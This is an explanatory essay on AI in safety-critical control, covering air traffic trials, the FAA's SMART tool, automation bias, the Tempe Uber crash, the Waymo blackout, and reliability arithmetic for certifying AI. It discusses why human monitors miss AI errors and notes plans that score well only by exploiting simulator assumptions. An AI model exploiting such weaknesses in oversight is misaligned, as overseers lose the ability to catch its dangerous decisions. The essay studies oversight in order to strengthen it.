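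Suppose a pilot at 30,000 feet wants to climb to 34,000, and another aircraft is crossing the path at 32,000. The two aircraft will be within 5 nautical miles of each other in two and a half minutes, and by then the climbing one must have reached 33,000 feet. At 1,500 feet per minute that takes two minutes, so a controller could clear it to 34,000 feet with 30 seconds to spare. In a simulator where aircraft climb at exactly that rate, nothing would go wrong. But if the pilot takes 20 seconds to start the climb and the aircraft manages only 1,200 feet per minute, it will be only 600 feet above the other, at 32,600 feet, when the two come within 5 miles. A trainee learns to stop the aircraft at 31,000 feet until the paths have crossed.

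A program that counts losses of separation would give both plans a perfect score. An instructor can see immediately that one of them depends on the aircraft climbing fast enough. This is a serious problem for tests that score only outcomes, including most of those on traffic signals and home energy, because a plan can score well in a simulator by relying on the simulator's assumptions.

The instructors' standard, that an instruction should stay safe without any follow-up, protects aircraft if the radio fails or the AI stops. Engineers have more reason to plan for an AI stopping than for a controller suddenly leaving the desk. While everything works, an AI may be able to operate safely with smaller margins than a busy human, because it can check every aircraft each time the radar updates and correct a slow climb early. Hawk's developers seem to accept the standard, since they plan to turn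 the instructors' feedback into numerical measures that future agents can aim for.

### The live shadow trials

The next step, planned for 2026, was a shadow trial, in which an AI receives live data and makes decisions that nobody carries out. According to Karp and Iannotta in the magazine *Aerospace America*, a one-way link would send flight data from the London Area Control Centre to Project Bluebird's digital twin of the airspace. An AI agent would give instructions to digital copies of the real aircraft, and researchers would compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty.

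The team had already run trials with recorded traffic. An agent handled the airspace between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled the layer above and commented on its work. The Turing Institute called the results "promising", which is hard to assess without figures.

Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) write in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin* that the live trial would be the first of its kind in the world. At the time, the team was still developing the ability to receive live data. Project Bluebird does not appear to have published any results from live trials by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether they have taken place. In January, NATS (2026) announced that it had used a platform based on the digital twin for another purpose, assessing people applying to become controllers.

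A successful shadow trial on live data would be good evidence that an agent can cope with late, incomplete and untidy data, but weaker evidence that its instructions would have kept real aircraft apart. Once the agent turns an aircraft that the human controller left alone, the simulated aircraft and the real one are in different places. From then on, the agent is controlling simulated traffic, and the result depends on how well the simulator predicts what pilots and aircraft would have done. In the exam exercises, when the simulator replayed the trainees' instructions, its aircraft were on average about a quarter of a nautical mile or less from where the college's own simulator had put them. That is quite accurate, but the comparison is with another simulator rather than with real aircraft.

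Success in the tests would not put an agent in charge. The Turing Institute told Karp and Iannotta that an autonomous controller would take "a very long time" to regulate, and that the team planned to look next at uses that were more realistic in the short to medium term. One of these is advising human controllers, which NATS also describes as the agents' future role on its *Project Bluebird* page.

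### SMART, the tool already in use

The AI that American air traffic facilities use today has a different job, which is to predict congestion and recommend changes to routes and schedules. The FAA extended this tool, called SMART, to all 22 en route centers in November. *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that SMART relies on predictive analytics, so it is apparently closer to a weather forecast than to a chatbot.

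In June the FAA gave Air Space Intelligence a 12-year contract worth $875 million. *FAA Picks ASI For Air Traffic Management Software* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the contract covers SMART and a second system, FMDS, and that both are meant to help the agency manage traffic before delays form. *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* (Daleo, 2026) reported the same month that early plans were to concentrate on airspace above 24,000 feet. On September 21 the FAA began using SMART for traffic around Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports.

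The FAA leaves the separation of aircraft to controllers, though its description of SMART can make the tool sound more like a controller than it is. *DC-area airports first to deploy AI tool for airspace management* (Graham, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that SMART can "identify potential conflicts before they occur". To controllers, a conflict is two aircraft that are about to get too close. SMART cannot be meant for conflicts that are minutes away, because its advice passes through several people before a local manager decides on it.

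SMART could contribute to an accident even though it only gives advice, which people have time to reject. If it underestimates a storm and managers accept its plan, too many aircraft could arrive in one controller's airspace at once, and an overloaded controller makes more mistakes. The controller may then have only seconds to solve a problem created by a plan made hours earlier, though the controller can also slow the flow of aircraft before that happens.

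Members of Congress have objected mainly to how little they know about the tool. In a letter of October 9, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), they wrote that they had seen no reports on safety tests and knew of no effort to train staff. Several sources had told them that frontline workers learned of the launch only days before it, or not at all. They also questioned the choice to test the tool in Washington so soon after the collision there.

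The letter cites recent cybersecurity incidents involving AI, including Anthropic's Mythos model, as a reason for concern about any AI in air traffic control. Those incidents involved language models that could run commands on other computers, so they are poor evidence about a tool that forecasts congestion and passes its advice to people. The questions about testing and training do not depend on that comparison and would be fair to ask about any new software in a control center.

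FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford has defended SMART in general terms. "It's going to be transformational," he told Reuters, adding that better tools lead to better decisions (The Jerusalem Post, *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*). That is plausible, but the published results are limited. The 180 reroutes that the FAA reported in November average fewer than four a day over the first seven weeks. The agency has not shown how many recommendations managers rejected, how often the forecasts were wrong or whether controllers' workloads changed.

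The timing is also hard to defend. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the lawmakers had asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards SMART would have to meet before it went nationwide. The FAA announced the expansion on November 10, 50 days after the launch, but a 90-day evaluation that began at launch would run until December 20. Two weeks after the announcement, all 22 centers were covered and, according to Ryan, House Democrats were again asking for details of safety tests, training and oversight.

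## What human supervisors catch and what they miss

Most of the arrangements described so far rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. A supervisor can have the information, time, skill and authority the job requires and still miss those mistakes. Psychologists and engineers were studying why this happens long before language models existed.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, describes the central paradox of human supervision. Engineers automate a process because a machine controls it better than a person does, and then they ask a person to check that the machine is controlling it properly. They also leave the person every task they could not work out how to automate. In an emergency, the operator faces a job that is "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who has been running the process all along.

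If a computer decides faster than a human supervisor and weighs more factors, the supervisor cannot repeat its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. That judgment is harder with language models, because their wrong answers can sound as good as their right ones.

### Attention when failures are rare

In laboratory studies that began in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch or listen for occasional signals, such as a double step by the pointer of a clocklike device. They noticed fewer signals after the first half hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the 75 years of research that followed. Researchers still disagree about whether tired observers see less well, become more reluctant to report what they see, or stop looking for a while, and all three may happen at once.

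Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a row of six disks appeared every two seconds, and people had to report when one disk was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2 to 36 percent. When larger disks were rare, people detected a smaller proportion of them, although they also raised fewer false alarms. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports the same pattern in baggage screening, medical imaging and the detection of road hazards. If one in 1,000 of an AI's decisions is dangerous, those decisions are 20 times rarer than the larger disks were at their rarest.

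This decline also occurs outside the laboratory, although some psychologists blame it on the artificial and very dull tasks used there. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* responds that drivers of automated cars get worse at detecting critical events over time, as do people doing surveillance and military monitoring. According to *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, even highly trained lifeguards become markedly less vigilant within 10 minutes of continuous watching. The objection is still a good reason not to apply the laboratory figure of half an hour to every control room.

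Giving supervisors something to do may not keep them attentive. Bainbridge mentions the old method of making operators log readings by hand, and observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### Deferring to a machine that is usually right

Automation bias often starts as a sensible habit. If an AI is right 999 times in 1,000, a supervisor who accepts all its decisions will be right just as often, and may well do better than one who disputes them. But the supervisor who accepts everything will miss the one error in 1,000 that supervisors are there to catch.

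Much of the experimental evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent. There was no real AI, so the study measured how people respond to advice they think comes from AI.

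People trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician then diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If all the harm came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points on average.

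However, the trial compared bad AI advice with good AI advice and had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may be due to the good advice helping rather than the bad advice doing harm.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7 percent of cases an expert replaced a correct earlier answer with a wrong one that the AI suggested.

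One common measure of such influence is the weight of advice:

weight = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

An expert who estimates 40 percent, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 50 has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. That is reasonable if the AI is about as good as the expert, but a serious mistake if the AI is far off. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own. Under a time limit, experts relied on the AI more and made larger errors, though they did not give in to wrong advice more often. The effect of the time limit is the study's most relevant result for real-time critical decisions, because the supervisor is always short of time.

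Supervisors may also leave errors uncorrected because fixing them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort. A control-room screen that lets operators accept an AI's command with one click but requires a written reason to reject it would create the same incentive.

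Some evidence is more favorable to human supervision. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 percent of a medical model's responses. Cardiologists who supervised the model usually identified such errors, and the cardiologists and model together made fewer errors overall.

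So automation bias is not inevitable, and experts with time to think can catch many errors. But the radiologists and pathologists were also experts, and their experience reduced the bias without removing it.

### Checking the work of an AI agent

The experiment that most closely resembles supervising a modern AI agent comes from software. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two it contained a silent error that passed the checks. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

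Participants found and fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent errors for which there were results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a manager would have learned very little by asking them whether they had checked properly.

The time people spent was a better guide to whether they would catch the error. Those who caught it took 10.8 minutes on average, and those who missed it took 5.8. Those who caught it also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Skill helped too, with 57 percent of advanced programmers catching the error compared with 17 percent of beginners, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch did not distinguish people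 who caught the error from those who missed it.

The results are not an estimate of how often grid dispatchers catch errors, since most participants were intermediate programmers and none risked causing an accident. The test was too easy in one respect, though, because a third of the tasks contained a silent error and another third an obvious one. This gave participants far more reason to be suspicious than someone whose AI fails once in 1,000 decisions.

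### Fading skills and the missing picture

A supervisor who notices a problem may then have to take over. Bainbridge points out that an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for years may now perform like an inexperienced operator. Emergencies that require a takeover usually demand more skill than normal operation.

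Knowledge fades in the same way. In 1983, Bainbridge reported a concern that early automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. This argument is plausible, but it is not a measurement, and it can't be used to estimate how quickly a controller working with a language model would lose skill.

Even a fully skilled person needs time to understand what is going on. Bainbridge describes operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. They built up predictions and plans, which raw readings on a screen cannot replace. Gaube and colleagues note that AI can predict flight paths in air traffic control, so controllers no longer have to simulate them in their heads. This saves effort on a normal day, but if the AI stops, the controller has to start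 those simulations from nothing, with aircraft already converging. The earlier time budget for two head-on airliners allowed five seconds for judging the AI's proposal, on the assumption that the controller already understood the situation.

Automation can also hide a fault until it can no longer compensate for it. Suppose a tank has a slow leak and the controller opens the inlet valve a little further each hour to maintain the water level. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open, then drops suddenly. By the time the operator takes over, the problem is hours old. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to detect unusual corrections and to fail obviously.

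Bainbridge thought that a process whose failures develop within seconds needs a reliable automatic response rather than a human ready to take over. If nobody can provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built.

### The arithmetic of catching errors

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions a day and one of them is dangerous. If the supervisor catches a share c of the dangerous ones, the average number of days between misses is 1 ÷ (1 − c).

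| Share caught | Average time between misses |
|---|---|
| 39 percent (as in the coding experiment) | 1.6 days |
| 90 percent | 10 days |
| 99 percent | 100 days |
| 99.9 percent | 2.7 years |

The supervisor would have to catch 3,649 of 3,650 dangerous decisions, or about 99.97 percent, to miss only one in ten years. People did not come close to that rate in any of the experiments above. Other safeguards or luck may prevent an accident after a miss, but a supervisor who catches 90 percent would still miss about 36 dangerous decisions a year.

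False alarms are also a problem. If the supervisor doubts 1 percent of the 999 good decisions, they will raise about ten false alarms a day, compared with 0.9 real catches, so only about one objection in 12 is correct. A supervisor who learns this from experience will probably object less often and therefore catch fewer of the dangerous decisions.

The false alarms can also do harm, because in each one the supervisor replaces a good decision with a different one. If the replacement is dangerous one time in 100, the supervisor introduces a dangerous decision every ten days, as often as one slips through. Supervision is still clearly worthwhile in this example, since it reduces dangerous decisions from one a day to one every five days, but that is a much smaller benefit than "a human checks everything" suggests.

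A better AI helps less than one might expect. Suppose an AI makes one dangerous decision a day and its supervisor catches 90 percent of them, so that one gets through every ten days on average. The AI is then improved until it makes only one every ten days, but the supervisor now catches only half. One still gets through every 20 days, which makes the AI and supervisor together only twice as safe, although the AI itself is ten times safer.

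### When both are misled by the same evidence

A second check may improve these numbers. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that an AI that catches only 70 percent of hazards can still be useful beside a person who catches 80 percent. The person misses 20 percent of hazards and the AI misses 30 percent. If their misses are independent, 6 percent of hazards (0.2 × 0.3) get past both.

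As with the 22 control centers in the earlier storm example, the multiplication works only if the failures are independent. If the AI misses everything the person misses, together they still miss 20 percent, the same as the person alone.

The same applies when a person supervises an AI. Suppose, as before, that the AI makes one dangerous decision a day, and that one in five of these comes from a faulty sensor whose reading also appears on the supervisor's screen. If the supervisor catches 90 percent of the other errors but only 10 percent of those caused by the sensor, the overall catch rate falls to 74 percent (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and a dangerous decision gets through about every four days instead of every ten.

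A supervisor who caught every ordinary error would still miss a sensor error every five or six days, and three colleagues looking at the same screen would mostly miss the same errors.

### One supervisor and one car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and one operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds.

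| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards a mobile phone |
| 5.6 | The software detects the pedestrian but does not classify them as one |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and the pedestrian is where an attentive driver would normally look |
| 1.2 | The software calculates that a collision is imminent but holds back hard braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
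| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

The software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian between vehicle, bicycle and "other". Each time, it treated the pedestrian as a new object and ignored the earlier positions, so it never predicted the path correctly.

The operator did not have this problem. Street lighting was sufficient, nothing blocked the view, and the car had an ordinary brake pedal. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. A supervisor's independent view of the road helps only if the supervisor is watching it.

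Uber relied most on the operator when the operator had the least time to react. Its engineers had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from causing violent braking and to let the operator take control. If full braking after the delay could no longer prevent a crash, the software would not brake hard, even to reduce the force of the impact.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the operator looked down for nearly a third of the trip. The crash is weak evidence about the laboratory findings, because choosing to watch television is different from losing concentration after half an hour of trying to pay attention. The NTSB nevertheless calls such distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation, and notes that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. Uber's test cars had already driven that route about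 50,000 times.

Uber's management had made the lapse more likely and harder to discover. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Even so, they identified 18 operators who broke the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight among the contributing factors.

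When testing resumed, Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera system that sends an alert if the driver looks away for several seconds. These changes address what happened in Tempe, but the camera would not detect a driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else. In the coding experiment, eye movements did not reliably show who was checking effectively.

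### Many cars and few supervisors in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had a fleet of driverless robotaxis on the streets at the time. When a car's software has low confidence about how to proceed, it sends a request for advice to a remote worker. The worker does not take control of the car, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

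Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. Confirmation requests spiked, causing a backlog that delayed answers, and some cars waited where they were and added to the congestion.

At a city hearing in March 2026, officials cited Waymo data on 1,593 robotaxi stoppages. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that each lasted at least two minutes. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once. The company had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

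Such a team can be large enough on ordinary days but too small when many cars need help at once. If 800 cars each need one minute of help an hour, at random times, they keep about 13 people busy. If all 800 ask at the same moment, 70 people spending a minute on each car need more than 11 minutes to answer them all. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that all 70 are on duty and have no other cities to look after. A commentary from Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that such gridlock is hard to resolve if remote staff deal with each car separately.

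SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. A city employee who called Waymo's hotline for first responders spent 53 minutes on hold. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

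The supervisors in San Francisco received too many requests at once. Unlike the operator in Tempe, they did not overlook a dangerous decision, but a car that waits for permission can still cause harm when an ambulance is behind it.

Waymo responded by reducing the need for supervision. It can now send information about a regional power cut to the whole fleet, so that cars at dark signals do not have to request help from remote staff. Thousands of successful crossings suggest that this is reasonable, although Waymo's account omits how often remote staff had corrected a car. People now make the decision for the whole fleet instead of at each intersection, which gives them more time to decide well but means that a wrong instruction affects every car.

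### What improves supervision

The best-supported remedy for automation bias is to have people form their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. Explanations from the AI are less dependable, because they can increase over-reliance and help mainly when checking the answer is much easier than working it out.

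Supervisors who decide before seeing the AI's recommendation spend as long as they would without AI. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. Deciding first suits a storm plan for the afternoon or a sequence for restoring power, but not 1,000 decisions a day, which is one about every 86 seconds around the clock.

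A quicker alternative is to show the supervisor which recommendations to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Three of its recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a green, amber or red rating for each recommendation, based on scores from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial cannot separate the effect of the colours from that of the accuracy figure. The ratings would also do little to reveal a mistake that all the models make.

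Breaks and feedback help people stay attentive, at least in the laboratory. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate review, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in attention. Mackworth found that telling people how well they were doing helped, while urging them to pay attention had no effect. A control room would need someone else to watch during the breaks.

A system can test its supervisor by occasionally showing a deliberately bad decision, blocking it from taking effect and reporting whether the supervisor noticed. These planted errors give supervisors feedback and errors to catch more often. The evidence for this approach is promising but indirect. Participants in the coding experiment caught 28 percent of silent errors in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing their results. There was no comparison group, so practice may explain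 some of the improvement.

The same experiment suggests that an obvious failure makes people more alert only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is based on six people. If the pattern is real, planted errors would have to be frequent to keep supervisors alert, but Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a computer if someone artificially makes it fail more often. Telling supervisors that tests exist, and identifying each one afterwards, might reduce that problem. Planted errors would also let managers measure how often supervisors catch errors, which they can rarely do otherwise, though only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

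The arithmetic implies a limit on how many systems one person should supervise, but these studies did not test what that limit should be. Uber's return to two operators was sensible, though the NTSB said only that this change and the camera alerts begin to address the problem. Fleet regulation should address how many requests can arrive together and how long the last one waits, not the average ratio of staff to cars. Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's city supervisors its ratio of remote staff to cars.

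To keep operators' skills from fading, Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in every shift. The argument is strong, but Bainbridge gives no figures for how much practice is enough. If the AI is the safer controller, each period of manual control also adds some risk. Simulators avoid that risk and let people rehearse rare emergencies, but they cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined. Bainbridge therefore advised teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than fixed responses, and expected operators of the most reliable systems to need the most training because they get so little practice at work.

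## How much evidence unsupervised use would need

If human supervisors will miss some of a model's errors, the model must rarely make dangerous ones. Engineers express this as a dangerous failure rate, the number of failures per hour or per decision that can cause harm. Several industries have long had numerical limits for this rate, but showing that a system meets a limit is much harder than setting one.

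### The targets and what they count

The best-known reliability target comes from civil aviation and allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds. Over 30 years, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure from just one of the many systems on board. They also mention an American air traffic control computer limited to three seconds of downtime a year, and a processor for urban trains limited to one failure per trillion hours.

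The aviation target counts only catastrophic failures, roughly those that could bring down the aircraft. The version Littlewood and Strigini cite also excludes software faults. The industry's guide to certifying aircraft software set no numerical limit for these faults because its drafters did not trust any available method of estimating them. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators were in effect demanding a very low failure rate, then accepting weaker evidence because nobody could prove that rate had been achieved.

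IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For equipment that works continuously, each level limits the number of dangerous failures per hour. For a device that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown system, each level limits the probability that the device fails when needed.

Both limits apply to a particular safety function, such as never giving two crossing streams of traffic a green light at the same time. A signal that freezes on red in all directions causes a traffic jam, but this is not a dangerous failure of that function.

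Limits on failures per hour look even stricter when converted to limits per decision. SIL 4 allows at most one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. A signal that makes a decision every 20 seconds makes 180 an hour, so this limit is equivalent to one dangerous failure per 18 billion decisions.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without such a failure is e^(−λn). If it has run for n hours without one, an engineer can ask how high λ could be before a clean record had only a 5 percent chance of happening:

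e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n hours without a dangerous failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n per hour. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone cannot show that.

A city with 1,000 signals accumulates about 8.8 million signal-hours a year. The last column shows how long the city would take to confirm each target if a language model ran every signal without a dangerous failure.

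| Target | At most one dangerous failure per | Failures this allows in the city | Time needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 100,000 hours | 88 a year | 12.5 days |
| SIL 2 | 1 million hours | 9 a year | 4 months |
| SIL 3 | 10 million hours | 1 a year | 3.4 years |
| SIL 4 | 100 million hours | 1 in 11 years | 34 years |
| Aviation target | 1 billion hours | 1 in 114 years | 340 years |

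The target the city could check in four months would allow about nine dangerous failures a year. Many of these would not cause a crash, but residents would hardly call that rate safe. Confirming the limit of one failure in 11 years would take 34 years, because the test must last about three times as long as the interval the city wants to guarantee.

Even one failure during the test would raise the upper limit to about 4.7/n, so the city would need six and a half months instead of four to show a rate of at most one failure per million hours.

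Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who starts with no opinion about a system, then sees it run for t hours without failure, should give it only an even chance of surviving another t hours. After four months without a failure, the city would have even odds of getting through the next four.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The rule of three assumes that failures are independent, that the software stays the same and that future conditions resemble those of the test. It also assumes that someone notices every dangerous failure. A conflict monitor would detect green signals shown to crossing streams of traffic at the same time, but it would not detect that a slow pedestrian had too little time to cross.

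Four months from May to August usually include no snow. Adding more signals would not help, because they all have the same weather. Counting snowstorms would be better than counting hours. To show that the model mishandles at most 1 in 100 storms, the city would need about 300 without a mistake. At five storms a year, that would take 60 years.

Shared faults cause a similar problem. If a fault appears only with an unusual queue at a single junction, 1,000 signals will reveal it about 1,000 times as fast as one would. But if it appears when the clocks change or a supplier sends bad traffic data, every signal encounters it at the same time. For that kind of fault, the city has four months of evidence rather than 3 million hours, and the first failure may affect all 1,000 junctions.

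Updates are an even bigger obstacle for language models, because developers replace them often. If the city changed its model every four months, no version would accumulate more than about 3 million hours. Even after several decades, the city could not use any one version's clean record to show a rate below one per million hours.

The old record would still be useful evidence if the new version behaved much like its predecessor. Engineers often build trust in machinery this way, by strengthening one weak part, testing it and leaving the rest alone. But retraining a language model can change its answer to any question, so nobody knows which old tests they can safely skip. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that running the software for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to become confident in a fix.

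A change in traffic weakens old evidence even if the software stays the same. If the city opens a school beside a junction or allows electric scooters on its main roads, the model will receive inputs that were rare during the test. Littlewood and Strigini noted that software's reliability always depends on where people use it, and that engineers then had no method of converting a result from one environment to another.

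### The limits of testing

In the other classic paper on this problem, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, and a single failure would still be too little data for a reliable estimate.

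The two NASA researchers then asked whether fixing bugs during testing would help. In an earlier experiment, programmers had removed bugs from a program one at a time, and its probability of failing on a given input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug appears less often than the one before, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite similar data from some large systems, where about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

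Another idea is to have several different programs vote on each decision. If three programs each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence by running 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than it would predict. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone, as with the spatial question that 15 of 18 language models got wrong.

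Designers cannot solve this problem by testing whether programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably reveal no shared failures. An engineer who then assumed independence would estimate the rate of shared failures at about one in 10 billion hours, which is 1,000 times too low.

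These papers concern what engineers can know before they put a system into use, not whether they can build a very reliable one. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly had no more than three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they still stood by their basic message, but complained that others had turned it into a fixed numerical limit for all software, when the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

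The argument is even stronger for language models. Littlewood and Strigini thought that mathematical proofs might one day give almost complete assurance about conventional programs for small, well-understood problems. Nobody can produce such a proof for a general-purpose model with billions of learned parameters, so the case for its safety depends more on tests and experience.

### What robotaxis have shown

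Robotaxis are the best counterexample to this pessimism. They brake and steer without supervision, rely heavily on machine learning, and now have a long record on public roads.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove their safety. Road crashes in America were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that their death rate was 20 percent lower than that of human drivers, while allowing for some deaths, would take the same fleet about 11 billion miles and 500 years.

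Injuries are much more common than deaths, so testing for them takes less driving. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that self-driving cars matched the human rate of reported injuries.

Google's test cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles by then, almost always with a person ready to take over. By the end of June 2026, the project's successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In its safety data, Waymo compares those miles with human driving as follows.

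| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The counts include crashes that other drivers caused. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance, and Waymo had about 3. A count that small could be partly luck, but even if Waymo's true average over that distance was 9, that would still be 84 percent fewer than human drivers. The improvement was greatest for collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 15 injury crashes instead of an expected 404.

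The comparison group is ordinary passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties, weighted toward the areas where Waymo drives most. It includes drunk and distracted drivers. That is the right comparison for judging whether Waymo makes today's roads safer, but a sober, attentive driver would set a higher standard.

Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82, so Waymo would still have an advantage.

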